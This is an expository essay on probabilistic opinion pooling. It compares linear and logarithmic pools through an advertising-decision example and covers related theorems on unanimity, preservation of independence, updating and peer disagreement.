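The player draws cards at random and must choose whether to stop at the first marked card or the first unmarked one. The player receives 10 if that card is a winner. A player who knew that the final card would be red would prefer an unmarked one, which wins 90 per cent of the time instead of 80. So would a player who knew that it would be blue, because unmarked blue cards win 10 per cent of the time and marked blue cards never win. Yet stopping at a marked card is worth 7.2 on average, and stopping at an unmarked one only 1.8.

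The numbers in the card game are the same as the firm's, and in the game the higher one is clearly the right one to use. Nine tenths of the marked cards are red, but only a tenth of the unmarked ones are, so a player who waits for a marked card improves the chance of getting a red one. Blyth concluded that the principle does not apply to acts that involve a sequence of operations, such as drawing repeatedly. According to Pearl, Blyth recalled in 2015 that Savage was at first concerned about the example and later denied that it was a counterexample.

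The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a simpler case with no repeated drawing. Suppose the election is for mayor, and the businessman has good reason to think that buying the property would help the Democrat, whom he expects to be a disaster for the city. Buying may then be the better deal whoever has won, but a terrible one before the vote, because it makes the Democrat more likely to win. Savage's example avoids this problem only because nobody supposes that one purchase could swing a presidential election. Jeffrey therefore restricted the principle to cases where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts.

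Pearl thinks this restriction excludes too much. In many medical studies, people with certain characteristics are more likely to seek treatment, so the characteristic and the treatment are dependent even though taking the treatment doesn't change the characteristic. He argues that one need only exclude cases in which the act itself changes the probability of the event. He derives the principle on the condition that the event is equally probable whichever act the agent carries out. The expected value of each act is then an average over the event and its opposite, with the same weights for both acts. Blyth's game and the election for mayor both fail this condition.

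Jeffrey's and Pearl's restrictions on the sure-thing principle give different results for the firm. Under the averaged opinion, the probability that Ines has the right probabilities is 0.9 given advertising and 0.1 given no advertising, so under Jeffrey's restriction the principle does not apply and cannot rule out advertising. But advertising doesn't cause Ines to be right, so under Pearl's restriction the principle does apply, and the firm should not advertise. This disagreement is part of the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory.

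Pearl's version can be hard to apply in practice because it requires a judgement about what the act would change, which the four pooled probabilities do not contain. They are equally compatible with an advertisement that drives the rival out and one that has no effect. A firm that received only the pooled table, without knowing that both advisers thought advertising had no influence, could not tell whether the principle applied.

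### What unconditional values guarantee

When acts are ranked by unconditional expected value and the sources share the same payoffs, the linear pool never reverses a unanimous ranking. The pool's expected value for an act is w₁E₁ + … + wₙEₙ, where Eᵢ is source i's unconditional expected value for that act. The weights are the same for every act, so if every source ranks B above A, the pool does too. This holds whatever the sources think the agent will do.

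Elkin and Pettigrew call this requirement *Ex Ante Pareto*, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. In economics, the Pareto principle is that a group should respect its members' unanimous preferences. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, three donors, Gail, Harb and Isamu, agree about how good every outcome would be but assign the outcomes different probabilities. They want a joint list of the charities that do the most good per dollar. It would be odd for the list to rank one charity above another when all three donors expect the second to do more good.

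Linear pooling meets the requirement, and by a theorem that the economist Philippe Mongin published in 1995, no other standard rule can guarantee it. Elkin and Pettigrew give a geometrical proof of the version for shared payoffs. They treat each opinion as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the states. The weighted averages of the sources' opinions fill a region with no dents or holes, such as the line between two points or the triangle between three. If a pooling rule gives a point outside that region, a flat surface separates it from all the sources' points. That surface corresponds to a gamble with a payoff for each state. The gamble's expected payoff is below some fixed sum on every source's probabilities but above it on the pool's. Every source would therefore choose the fixed sum over the gamble, while someone acting on the pool would choose the gamble.

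For example, Rodrigo and Stefan both put the chance of no rain at 1/2, but the logarithmic pool of their opinions is about 0.515. Someone who acted on the pool would pay 51 for a ticket worth 100 if it stays dry, though neither Rodrigo nor Stefan would.

The proof shows that a rule satisfying the requirement must always produce some weighted average of the sources' opinions, but it doesn't show that the weights must stay the same when the opinions change. A rule that gave more weight to the more confident adviser would also satisfy the requirement.

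Mongin's theorem supports linear pooling only for an agent who ranks actions by their unconditional values. Linear pooling is the rule guaranteed never to overrule a unanimous ranking by those values. But when the firm uses conditional values, linear pooling makes it advertise even though every source recommends against advertising.

The guarantee requires shared payoffs. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two friends, Jasper and Kamal, deciding whether to see a film that is either a nature documentary or a casino heist. Jasper gives the documentary a probability of 3/4, and he values seeing it at 3 and seeing the heist at −5. Kamal has the opposite probabilities and tastes. Each gives going an expected value of 1 and staying at home a value of 0. If they average their probabilities, each type of film gets a probability of 1/2. Going then has an expected value of −1 by either friend's tastes, so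 the pair stays at home although both wanted to go.

Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, summarises why a more sophisticated rule does not solve the problem. To respect unanimous preferences, a group must value each act by a weighted sum of its members' expected values. If the members share their payoffs, this sum reduces to those payoffs weighted by the averaged probabilities, which is linear pooling. If their payoffs differ as well as their probabilities, the sum generally does not correspond to any single set of probabilities combined with a single set of payoffs. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish had proved in 1989 that when two people differ in both respects, the group can act as a single expected-value maximiser and respect every unanimous preference only by adopting one person's probabilities and values outright.

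Some unanimous preferences may not deserve this respect. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, discusses two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel, largely because each is confident of winning. Averaging their probabilities and values makes the duel a bad idea, and so does combining the probabilities geometrically instead of averaging them. Dietrich follows Mongin in calling such a unanimity *spurious*, since it rests on conflicting beliefs. Jasper and Kamal's wish to see the film is also spurious, but Ines and Paul's agreement is not, because their advice would stay the same if either adopted the other's probability of withdrawal.

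### When acts have probabilities of their own

In Mongin's theorem, only states have probabilities. An agent who uses conditional values needs probabilities for acts too, which changes the problem of respecting unanimous preferences. Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in which every proposition, including one such as "the firm advertises", has both a probability and a value. A proposition's value is the expected value conditional on that proposition being true.

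Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, asks when a group with preferences of this kind can respect its members' unanimous preferences about every proposition, not just the acts open to the group. He first proves that the group's product of probability and value for each proposition must then be a weighted sum of the members' products. He assumes a modest amount of variety in the members' preferences and measures each person's values from what that person expects before learning anything. The formula for the linear pool has a similar sum in its numerator. Dividing the product by the proposition's probability gives its value. If everyone agrees on the probabilities, the group's values are sums of the members' values, on suitable scales.

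His main result is that, under two further assumptions, such agreement is compulsory. A group can respect every unanimous preference only if its members all assign the same probability to every proposition, and the group assigns it too. The further assumptions are strong:

- *Independence*: for anything a person could find good or bad, there is some proposition that this person finds exactly as good or bad and that leaves everyone else indifferent.
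- *Unboundedness*: everyone's values extend without limit in both directions.

Broome doubts that these assumptions often hold. Most people would put a nuclear war near the bottom of their scale, for example, but independence requires a prospect just as bad for one person that everybody else regards calmly. He shows by counterexample that his conclusion can fail if either assumption is dropped. In one case the two members have different probabilities, the group's probabilities are the equal-weight average of theirs, and the group still never overrules them. So disagreement about probabilities doesn't always lead to a reversal, even with conditional values.

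The reversal doesn't follow from Broome's theorem, because advisers to a single client do not satisfy its assumptions. Ines and Paul both value the firm's worst outcome, paying for advertising and seeing the rival stay, at −1, so nothing can be that bad in Ines's view and neutral in Paul's. They disagree about how likely the firm is to advertise, and this related cause produces the reversal. *Bayesian utilitarianism and probability homogeneity* (Bradley 2005) also addresses how this kind of aggregation relates to agreement on probabilities.

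Broome accepts that conditional values may be a poor guide to decisions, but defends them as a measure of how good a prospect is. He argues that if someone would be pleased to learn that they were going to do something, there is a natural sense in which it would be better if they did it. This defence doesn't remove the conflict between the pool and the advisers. Ines would be sorry to learn that the firm was going to advertise, since she would then expect 8 instead of 9, and Paul would be sorry too, but someone who held the average of their opinions would be glad.

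## What logarithmic pooling preserves, and why no standard rule preserves everything

Replacing the arithmetic average with a geometric one removes the reversal in the firm's case. The table applies the logarithmic pool, with equal weights, to Ines's and Paul's opinions in the main example:

| | Firm advertises, rival withdraws | Firm advertises, rival stays | No advertising, rival withdraws | No advertising, rival stays |
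|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Paul | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Geometric average | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The geometric averages sum to 0.36, and dividing each by 0.36 gives 0.25. Withdrawal then has a probability of 0.5 whether or not the firm advertises. If advertising costs 1, its conditional expected value is 4, compared with 5 for not advertising, so not advertising is better under the pooled probabilities, as it is under Ines's and Paul's.

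### Why geometric averaging keeps two matters independent

A source that treats the act and the state as independent gives each atom the probability aᵢ × sᵢ, where aᵢ is its probability for the act and sᵢ its probability for the state. For two sources with weights w and 1 − w, the geometric average is:

(a₁s₁)^w × (a₂s₂)^(1−w) = [a₁^w × a₂^(1−w)] × [s₁^w × s₂^(1−w)]

The first bracket depends only on the act and the second only on the state. Rescaling divides every atom by the same number, so the pooled probability is still an act part multiplied by a state part, which means the act and the state are independent. The same algebra works for any weights and any number of sources, acts and states, as long as the atoms are exactly the act-state combinations.

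The result also follows from how the rule treats evidence. When a source learns that the firm has advertised, it drops the atoms without advertising and divides the probabilities of the rest by the probability it gave to advertising. In the geometric average, these divisions multiply every remaining atom's probability by the same constant, which cancels when the pool is rescaled to sum to one. The pool's opinion given an act is therefore the logarithmic pool of the sources' opinions given that act. Neither Ines's view of the rival nor Paul's changes with the act, so the pool's view doesn't either, however likely each of them thought the firm was to advertise. If Ines has nine tenths of the weight, the logarithmic pool gives withdrawal a probability of about 0.85 under both acts, whereas the linear pool gives 0.89 with advertising and 0.5 without.

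*Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) separates two versions of this property. Pooling and updating commute for any weights when the evidence only rules out some atoms. When the evidence only makes some atoms more likely relative to others, pooling and updating commute if the weights sum to one, as they do in the logarithmic pool. If the weights summed to two, pooling after the update would count this evidence twice.

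For a yes-or-no question, logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the experts' odds, which *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) interprets as averaging their Bayesian evidence. A near-certain expert therefore counts for much more than one who leans neither way. If one expert gives an event a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.5, the logarithmic pool is about 0.03, while the linear pool is about 0.25.

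### A disagreement about a third matter

The guarantee fails once the opinions cover something besides the act and the state. Suppose Ines and Paul now both think that advertising and withdrawal are each 50 per cent likely and independent of each other. The firm's questionnaire also covers whether the local newspaper will run a story about the market. If both companies make their move or neither does, Ines thinks a story is 90 per cent likely and Paul thinks it is 10 per cent likely. If only one does, both advisers think a story is 50 per cent likely.

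There are now eight atoms. Each row of the table describes two of them, which have the same probabilities:

| | Ines | Paul | Geometric average | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies move, or neither; story | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.094 |
| Both companies move, or neither; no story | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.094 |
| Only one company moves; story | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
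| Only one company moves; no story | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.156 |

The geometric averages of all eight atoms sum to 0.8, and dividing each by 0.8 gives the last column. Adding the atoms with and without a story gives the logarithmic pool's probabilities for advertising with withdrawal, 0.1875, and advertising without withdrawal, 0.3125. The probability of withdrawal is therefore 0.1875 ÷ 0.5 = 0.375 if the firm advertises and 0.625 if it does not. The linear pool gives each of the eight atoms 0.125, so the probability of withdrawal stays at 0.5 whether or not the firm advertises.

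This is enough to reverse a preference that both advisers share. Suppose withdrawal is still worth 10 to the firm, the story makes no difference to its profit, and a supplier now pays the firm 1 to advertise. Both advisers value advertising at 6 and not advertising at 5. Under the logarithmic pool, the conditional expected value of advertising is 1 + 3.75 = 4.75, and that of not advertising is 6.25. The firm would therefore choose not to advertise, because its advisers disagree about the newspaper. Unconditional values avoid this reversal, as they did with the linear pool, because the pooled probability of withdrawal is still 0.5 overall.

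The new dependence appears because a geometric average is smaller than an arithmetic one wherever the sources disagree. For any third matter Z, the pooled probability of an act-state combination is proportional to the geometric average of the sources' probabilities for that combination, multiplied by an *agreement factor*:

agreement factor = sum, over the possible outcomes z of Z, of the geometric average of the sources' values of P(z | act, state)

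The factor is 1 for combinations where the sources agree about Z and less than 1 where they disagree. Ines and Paul agree about the story when only one company moves. When both or neither move, the factor is 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6, so the pool shifts probability away from those two combinations.

Several disagreements of this kind compound. If the questionnaire had three such questions, and the advisers treated the answers as independent given what the companies do, the factor would be 0.6³ = 0.216. The pooled probability of withdrawal would then be about 0.18 if the firm advertised and 0.82 if it did not. Linear pooling produced the same figures in the main example, with the acts swapped, but here Ines and Paul agree about everything that affects the firm's profit.

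Whoever drafts the questionnaire could thus change the firm's decision by including the newspaper. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, call it agenda manipulation when someone influences a group's probability for one event by adding or removing others. Linear pooling prevents this because its pooled probability for an event depends only on the sources' probabilities for that event.

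Event-by-event pooling is itself open to question. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) calls the general requirement contestable because people's views on related questions also seem relevant, but offers resistance to manipulation as a rationale for it. Dietrich and List add that event-by-event pooling is simpler to carry out, but find it implausible for composite events. A group that wants the probability of "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase" should surely consider what its members think about blizzards and about interest rates.

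### Which independences survive in a network

Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, worked out which kinds of independence each pool keeps when the sources hold opinions about many events. They represent an opinion as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run to each event from the events it directly depends on. If all sources draw the same diagram but fill in different probabilities, one might expect the pooled opinion to fit the diagram too. Whether it does depends on the pattern of arrows:

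| Pattern that all sources accept | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Two unconnected events and nothing else | Usually connects them | Keeps them independent |
| One event with arrows to two others | Usually connects the two others | Keeps the two others independent given the first event |
| Two unconnected events with arrows to a third | Usually connects the two | Usually connects the two |

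The barometer and the storm fit the middle row. If every source thinks the barometer is irrelevant to the storm once the air pressure is known, it remains irrelevant in the logarithmic pool. The firm, the rival and the newspaper fit the last row. The linear pool left the firm and the rival unconnected in that case only because the advisers gave them the same probabilities.

Pennock and Wellman prove that the logarithmic pool keeps every *Markov independence* that all the opinions share. A Markov independence holds when one event is independent of some others given all the remaining events in the model. Barometer and storm qualify because they are independent given the air pressure, which is the only other event in their model. The firm's choice and the rival's also qualify when the model contains nothing else. Once the model includes the newspaper, the two choices qualify only if they are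 independent given what the newspaper does, and both advisers' opinions make them dependent given that. For example, if Ines learned that there was a story, she would put the probability of withdrawal at about 0.64 given advertising and 0.36 given none.

The firm can check whether every source thinks the firm's choice is irrelevant to all the other matters taken together. If so, the logarithmic pool keeps the choice irrelevant to each of them. It is not enough for every source to think the choice is irrelevant to each matter separately. Ines puts the chance of a newspaper story at 0.7 whether or not the firm advertises, and Paul puts it at 0.3 either way. Both also regard the choice as irrelevant to what the rival does. But they think the choice affects how the story and the rival's action are correlated, which makes it relevant to the two taken together.

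A pool can keep some pairs independent and not others. In the example, the pooled probability of a story is 0.5 under either act, so the choice remains irrelevant to the newspaper even though it becomes informative about the rival. A firm whose profit depended only on the newspaper could use this pool safely. However, the choice remains irrelevant to the newspaper because the numbers are symmetric, and a less even pattern of disagreement would usually make it relevant.

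Pennock and Wellman give a procedure for building a network for the logarithmic pool. They first turn each source's diagram into a *Markov network* by replacing the arrows with plain lines and adding a line between any two events that have arrows to the same third event. They then draw a line in the pooled network wherever at least one source's network has one. The firm and the rival get their line in the first step, before any pooling, because both have arrows to the newspaper. A network for the linear pool would generally need a line between every pair of events, so it would be of little use.

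*Knowledge Combination in Graphical Multiagent Model* (2012) combines one model of how several agents behave with another learned from data. It uses the logarithmic pool because it is the only pool known to preserve independence structure in such models. The paper's networks have plain lines rather than arrows, so the guarantee for Markov independences applies.

### When the pool overrules everyone without a new dependence

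The logarithmic pool can also reverse a unanimous ranking when the choices aren't evidence about anything. In the earlier rain example, Rodrigo and Stefan disagree only about how heavy any rain would be. Each prefers a sure payment of 0.51 to a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry, but the ticket is worth about 0.515 under the logarithmic pool.

Neither option affects the weather or provides evidence about it. Switching from conditional to unconditional expected values removed the other reversals, but it therefore cannot remove this one. Mongin's theorem guarantees that the linear pool avoids it.

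The error in this example is small only because the disagreement is mild. If Rodrigo gave heavy rain 0.49 and light rain 0.01, and Stefan gave the reverse, the geometric average for each kind of rain would be 0.07. The pooled probability of no rain would then be 0.5 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.78. Someone acting on the pool would pay 0.75 for a ticket that both forecasters value at 0.50.

Elkin and Pettigrew report a similar result about accuracy, which Pettigrew proved in 2019. If a pooled opinion is not a weighted arithmetic average of the sources' opinions, then for a wide class of accuracy measures, there is another opinion that every source expects to be more accurate. Rodrigo and Stefan would both expect a forecast that gave no rain a probability of 0.5 to be more accurate than one that gave it 0.515, provided it assigned sensible probabilities to the two kinds of rain.

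Logarithmic pooling can fail to preserve a judgment that everyone shares, even when there are only four atoms. In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) describe a company board considering investments in an anvil factory and a balloon factory. Half the board gives the anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and the balloon factory 1/3, and the other half reverses these figures. All agree that the two outcomes are independent. A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both halves of the board put the chance of this at 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, so they expect a profit of about $560.

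The logarithmic pool gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. It therefore puts the chance that exactly one factory succeeds at 1/2, and the board turns down a bet that every member favours. This happens because the pool preserves independence. If each factory has an even chance and the two are independent, the chance of exactly one success must be 1/2. A pool that kept both the independence and the figure of 5/9 would have to give one factory a better than even chance and the other a worse one, which would favour the opinion of one half of the board over that of the other.

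A different problem arises when advisers agree that the act makes a small difference. On four atoms, the logarithmic pool keeps the direction of a connection that all advisers accept, so it avoids the Simpson's paradox that linear pooling can produce, but it does not keep the connection's size. Suppose Ines puts the probability of withdrawal at 0.945 with advertising and 0.895 without, while Paul puts it at 0.105 with advertising and 0.055 without. Both think advertising adds five percentage points, which are worth 0.5 to the firm. Advertising costs 1, so both advise against it.

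The equal-weight logarithmic pool puts the probability of withdrawal at about 0.59 with advertising and 0.41 without. Advertising now seems to add 17 points, so its value is 4.9, against 4.1 for not advertising, and it is the better choice under the pool. This happens because the pool preserves odds ratios. Doubling the odds of an event adds few percentage points when the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible, but many when it is about as likely as not. If the advisers believe that advertising causes the extra withdrawals, the reversal occurs under causal as well as evidential decision theory. Averaging their conditional probabilities arithmetically would keep the gap at five points.

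### The theorems about pooling event by event

Several theorems show that the properties conflict, so these failures are not limited to the two rules. The theorems build on a result that János Aczél and Carl Wagner published in 1980 and Kevin McConway in 1981. If there are at least three atoms, any rule that pools event by event and keeps any opinion on which all sources completely agree is a linear pool with fixed weights. Dietrich and List show that this result depends on asking about combinations of events as well as single ones. A group that wants probabilities only for a blizzard and for an interest-rate increase can use other event-by-event rules. The firm can't use those rules if it ranks acts by conditional expected value, because it then needs probabilities for acts and states together.

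Lehrer and Wagner used a version of this result in their 1983 reply to Laddaga. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- There are at least three atoms, and the rule gives coherent probabilities whatever coherent opinions the sources hold.
- If every source gives an atom probability zero, the pool does too.
- The pooled probability of an atom depends only on the sources' probabilities for that atom.
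- Whatever all sources judge independent stays independent in the pool.

Any rule that satisfies all four always copies the opinion of one fixed source. Laddaga had accepted the assumption about zeros. Lehrer and Wagner show that it amounts to respecting unanimous judgements that two propositions cannot both be true, which he had called desirable.

The proof first uses the earlier theorem to show that the first three assumptions force the rule to be a linear pool. Now suppose every source treats two propositions as independent. One source, with weight w, gives them probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and every other source gives them 2/3 and 1/3. Their covariance in the pool is then −w(1 − w) ÷ 9, by the covariance formula for two sources. Independence requires this to be zero, so each source must have either no weight or all of it. This example needs four atoms. With three, two propositions can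 be independent only if the source is certain about one of them, and Lehrer and Wagner give a separate example for that case.

This theorem does not cover the logarithmic pool, because rescaling makes each atom's pooled probability depend on the sources' probabilities for every other atom. In 1987 Christian Genest and Carl Wagner proved a theorem that does cover it, which Pennock and Wellman restate. Their theorem applies to any rule that makes an atom's pooled probability *proportional* to some function of the sources' probabilities for that atom, as linear pooling, logarithmic pooling and most other proposals do. When there are at least five atoms, no such rule preserves every independence the sources agree on unless it always follows one source.

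### Why four atoms escape

Two yes-or-no propositions divide the possibilities into four combinations. If these are the only atoms, with probabilities p₁ to p₄, the propositions are independent when p₁ × p₄ = p₂ × p₃. Except where a proposition is certain to be true or false, every independence among four atoms has this form. Geometric averaging preserves equalities of this form, so if the equation holds for every source, it also holds for the pool.

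With a fifth atom, at least one of the four combinations must contain two atoms. The condition for independence then involves a sum, such as (p₁ + p₅) × p₄ = p₂ × p₃, and geometric averaging does not preserve sums. The newspaper had this effect because it split each combination of act and state into a case with a story and a case without one.

Genest and Wagner's proof generalizes this. Suppose each source keeps its total probability for one combination but divides that total differently between the combination's two atoms. The sources still treat the two propositions as independent, and their probabilities for the other three combinations do not change. If the pool preserves independence, its weights for those three determine its weight for the remaining one, so that weight cannot change either. A rule that computes each atom's weight separately can keep the combination's weight unchanged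 for every possible division only by taking a weighted sum of the sources' probabilities, perhaps with a constant added. Such rules, including the linear pool, preserve every independence only when they follow a single source.

Geometric pooling preserves independence only up to four atoms, but the literature often states its contrast with linear pooling too simply. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes that linear pooling fails to preserve independence and says that geometric pooling "succeeds where linear pooling fails", which is too broad a claim for independence. Elkin and Pettigrew say that no multiplicative rule preserves independence unless it follows one source, which is correct in general but leaves out the four-atom case.

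One might object that these theorems demand too much, since many independences are accidents of arithmetic. In Lehrer and Wagner's example, someone gives horses a, b and c probabilities of 1/9, 2/9 and 4/9 of winning a race. Then "a or b wins" is independent of "b or c wins", but nobody would care whether a group preserved this independence. Russell and colleagues mention another of Wagner's examples, in which rolling an even number on a fair die is independent of rolling a multiple of three. Someone who thinks the die is loaded might happen to treat them as independent too.

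Pennock and Wellman therefore tried requiring a rule to preserve only independences between the model's basic events, such as advertising and withdrawal, and not those involving artificial combinations of them. Giving every atom the same probability, whatever the sources believe, would meet this weaker requirement because it makes all the basic events independent. But if the rule must also keep any opinion that all sources share completely, and must treat atoms in the proportional way described above, it again has to follow one source. The conflict comes entirely from independences that disappear once some other event in the model is known.

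These theorems concern rules that must work for every possible set of opinions, so they do not show that a particular pool will make a particular act relevant to a particular state. The linear pool preserves irrelevance whenever the sources agree on the probability of the act, and the logarithmic pool does so whenever each source treats the choice as irrelevant to everything else in the model taken together.

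Averaging the numbers attached to each arrow of a shared network, instead of whole joint opinions, does not fully solve the problem. For the firm, this would mean pooling the probability of advertising and the probability of withdrawal separately. Pennock and Wellman show that the result generally depends on how one draws the arrows. In their example, one source gives an event A probability 0.2, and gives another event B probability 0.4 if A occurs and 0.6 if not. A second source gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. Averaging these numbers makes the probability of both events 0.3. If the sources redraw the arrow from B to A without changing their opinions, the same method gives 0.333. Pennock and Wellman prove that, unless a rule follows one source, it cannot pool each set of numbers separately, depend only on the sources' joint opinions, and keep any opinion that all the sources share.

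### Updating against unanimity

Independence is not the only property that conflicts with the others. The board in *Groupthink* also shows what can happen when a group's rule does not commute with updating. Suppose the board uses linear pooling, averaging its members' current opinions whenever it has to decide. It accepts the stockbroker's bet because the average chance of exactly one success is 5/9. A year later the anvil factory fails, so the bet will pay only if the balloon factory succeeds. The stockbroker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails.

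Half the board puts the chance that the balloon factory fails at 1/3, and the other half puts it at 2/3. The average is 1/2, so the bet seems worth $18,500 and the board accepts. It has now paid $38,000 and will receive $37,000 whatever happens to the balloon factory. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered the opposite bet, with the same result. A board that conditioned its original average on the anvil factory's failure would have put the chance of balloon failure at 4/9 and refused the bet. But it would then be acting on a probability other than the average of its members' current opinions.

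The logarithmic pool avoids the loss by rejecting the first bet, and so overrules every member. Russell and colleagues show that some such choice is unavoidable. They consider rules that treat all members alike and treat all atoms alike. No rule of this kind can both commute with updating and keep every probability on which all members agree. The proof needs only two people and three atoms:

| | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 |
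|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Second person | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |
| Pool | 5/14 | 5/14 | 2/7 |

Both people give atom 3 a probability of 2/7, so the pool must do the same. Swapping the two people has the same effect as swapping atoms 1 and 2, so the pool must divide the rest equally between those atoms. If both people then learn that atom 1 is false, the first gives atoms 2 and 3 probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the second gives them 1/3 and 2/3. By the same symmetry, pooling these opinions must give 1/2 to each, but conditioning the pool in the table gives 5/9 and 4/9.

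Linear pooling produces the last row of the table and fails when the new information arrives. Logarithmic pooling gives each of the three atoms 1/3, which is consistent with the later probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2 but differs from the shared probability of 2/7 for atom 3. Russell and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises for groups of two, without assuming that the rule treats all atoms alike.

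They also prove that logarithmic pooling is nearly the only option for someone who puts updating first. If a rule commutes with updating, treats all atoms alike, and never jumps when opinions change slightly, it must be a weighted geometric average with rescaling. If the rule also preserves opinions that all members share completely, its weights sum to one. This result complements a 1984 theorem by Genest, which also covers uncertain evidence and assumes that the pool treats atoms in the proportional way. In another paper that year, Genest proved that a rule can pool event by event, commute with updating and preserve complete agreement only if it follows one source.

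### How the two pools compare

The table assumes that more than one source has weight and, for the logarithmic pool, that every source gives every atom a positive probability. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that a group can satisfy nearly all of these requirements by keeping a set of opinions instead of a single one, but then it has no single probability with which to calculate an expected value. The properties also don't settle which single-valued rule to use. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) observe in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the correct formula depends on what the sources' numbers represent and how the sources are related.

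| Requirement | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a probability for a single event on which all sources agree | Yes | Not always; it does if they agree about every atom |
| Pools event by event | Yes; with at least three atoms, no other rule does so and keeps complete agreement (Aczél and Wagner; McConway) | No |
| Gives the same result whether updating comes before or after pooling | No | Yes; the only such rule that treats atoms in the proportional way and keeps complete agreement (Genest) |
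| Preserves all unanimous independence | No | Only with four atoms or fewer |
| Respects unanimous rankings by unconditional expected value, with shared payoffs | Yes | No |
| Respects unanimous rankings by conditional expected value, with shared payoffs | No | No |

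## Whether the new dependence is an error or information

Laddaga's objection to averaging is strongest when people have a reason for treating two events as independent. Lehrer and Wagner based their reply on cases like the horse race, where the events are independent only because of the particular probabilities people happened to assign. They say the same of competing scientific hypotheses, and of any problem in which people assign probabilities directly to a list of mutually exclusive possibilities. If the members of a group disagree about those probabilities, Lehrer and Wagner see no reason to preserve the independence.

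Ines and Paul, by contrast, each judged the firm and the rival separately, decided that the two were unconnected, and multiplied the two probabilities. If Ines lowered her probability of withdrawal from 0.9 to 0.6, she would recalculate all four atoms and the two would still be independent. In the race, changing one horse's chances would usually destroy the independence. Kyburg and Pittarelli draw the same distinction. If the independences are "merely numerical artifacts", a pooling method that loses them has not failed. But experts sometimes intend an independence, and may use it to construct the rest of their opinion.

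Lehrer and Wagner concede part of this in a note. They accept that a prior judgement of independence matters in repeated trials, such as successive tosses of a coin, and that averaging can then produce puzzling results. Their reply therefore rebuts the demand that a pool preserve every independence its members agree on, but it does not answer Laddaga where people have theoretical reasons for treating two events as independent.

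The question returned in the philosophical debate about how people should respond when someone equally competent disagrees with them, known as peer disagreement. Jehle and Fitelson (2009) list several possible conditions on the response, including that two peers who revise their opinions should not reverse a judgement of conditional independence they shared at the start. Wagner (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, shows that a rule for equally weighted peers can almost never preserve every shared independence if it has to handle all possible opinions and pool them atom by atom.

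Under restrictions he considers more reasonable, however, Wagner finds a natural way to protect any fixed, finite list of *partitions*. A partition is a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. The firm needs only two: advertising or not, and withdrawing or staying. So a group that can name the important independences in advance can keep them, but it needs a reason beyond the probabilities for choosing those and not others.

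### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads either 90 or 10 per cent of the time, and the two rates are equally likely. Given either rate, the tosses are independent. The probability of heads on any one toss is 0.5, and the probability of two heads is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. After one head, the probability of another is therefore 0.41 ÷ 0.5 = 0.82.

These are the figures in the average of Ines's and Paul's opinions, and they are correct for the coin. The first head raises the probability that the coin favours heads from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes a second head more likely. Someone who treated the tosses as independent, with a probability of 0.5 each, would still give tails a probability of 0.5 after twenty heads in a row.

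If the firm is sure that exactly one of its advisers has the right probabilities, it is in the same position, and the new dependence is information.

Sometimes the sources themselves should give up a judgment of independence that they share. Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, generally defend preserving such agreements but describe an exception. Two people know that two urns have the same contents, either 99 red balls and 1 white or 99 white and 1 red. One person is convinced that the balls are mostly red, the other that they are mostly white, and each assumes the other agrees. Each therefore treats a draw from the first urn as irrelevant to a draw from the second. When they discover their disagreement, both should stop treating the draws as independent. If they give the two views equal weight, drawing a red ball from the first urn raises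 the probability of drawing red from the second from 0.5 to about 0.98.

Elkin and Wheeler contrast this with two meteorologists who disagree about the bias of a coin and the chance of rain in Riga tomorrow. The first assigns a probability of 0.2 to heads and 0.4 to rain, and the second assigns 0.6 and 0.55. Both consider the coin irrelevant to the weather. In their equal-weight average, however, the probability of rain is about 0.51 after heads and 0.45 after tails. Discovering that they disagree gives neither meteorologist a reason to treat the coin as evidence about the weather.

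The arithmetic is the same in both cases. But the two draws, unlike the coin and the rain, depend on a shared unknown fact, the contents of the urns.

### What the weights have to mean

*Combining Evidence* formalizes the informational reading. It treats the identity of the best source as unknown and uses the pooling weights as the initial probabilities that each source is the best. The linear pool and its re-weighting then follow from the ordinary rules of probability. The paper interprets a weight as the belief that a source's opinion is appropriate relative to the others, and the re-weighting as credit for having predicted the data well.

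The same paper defends the linear pool against Laddaga by arguing that it preserves agreement about evidence. If some data count as evidence for a hypothesis on every source's opinion, they also count as evidence for it on the pooled opinion. But this result requires the sources to agree on how probable the data are under each hypothesis. Ines thinks advertising is 90 per cent likely if the rival withdraws, and Paul thinks it is 10 per cent likely, so the result does not apply to them. In the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, both thought that advertising made withdrawal slightly less likely, but on their averaged opinion advertising made withdrawal much more likely.

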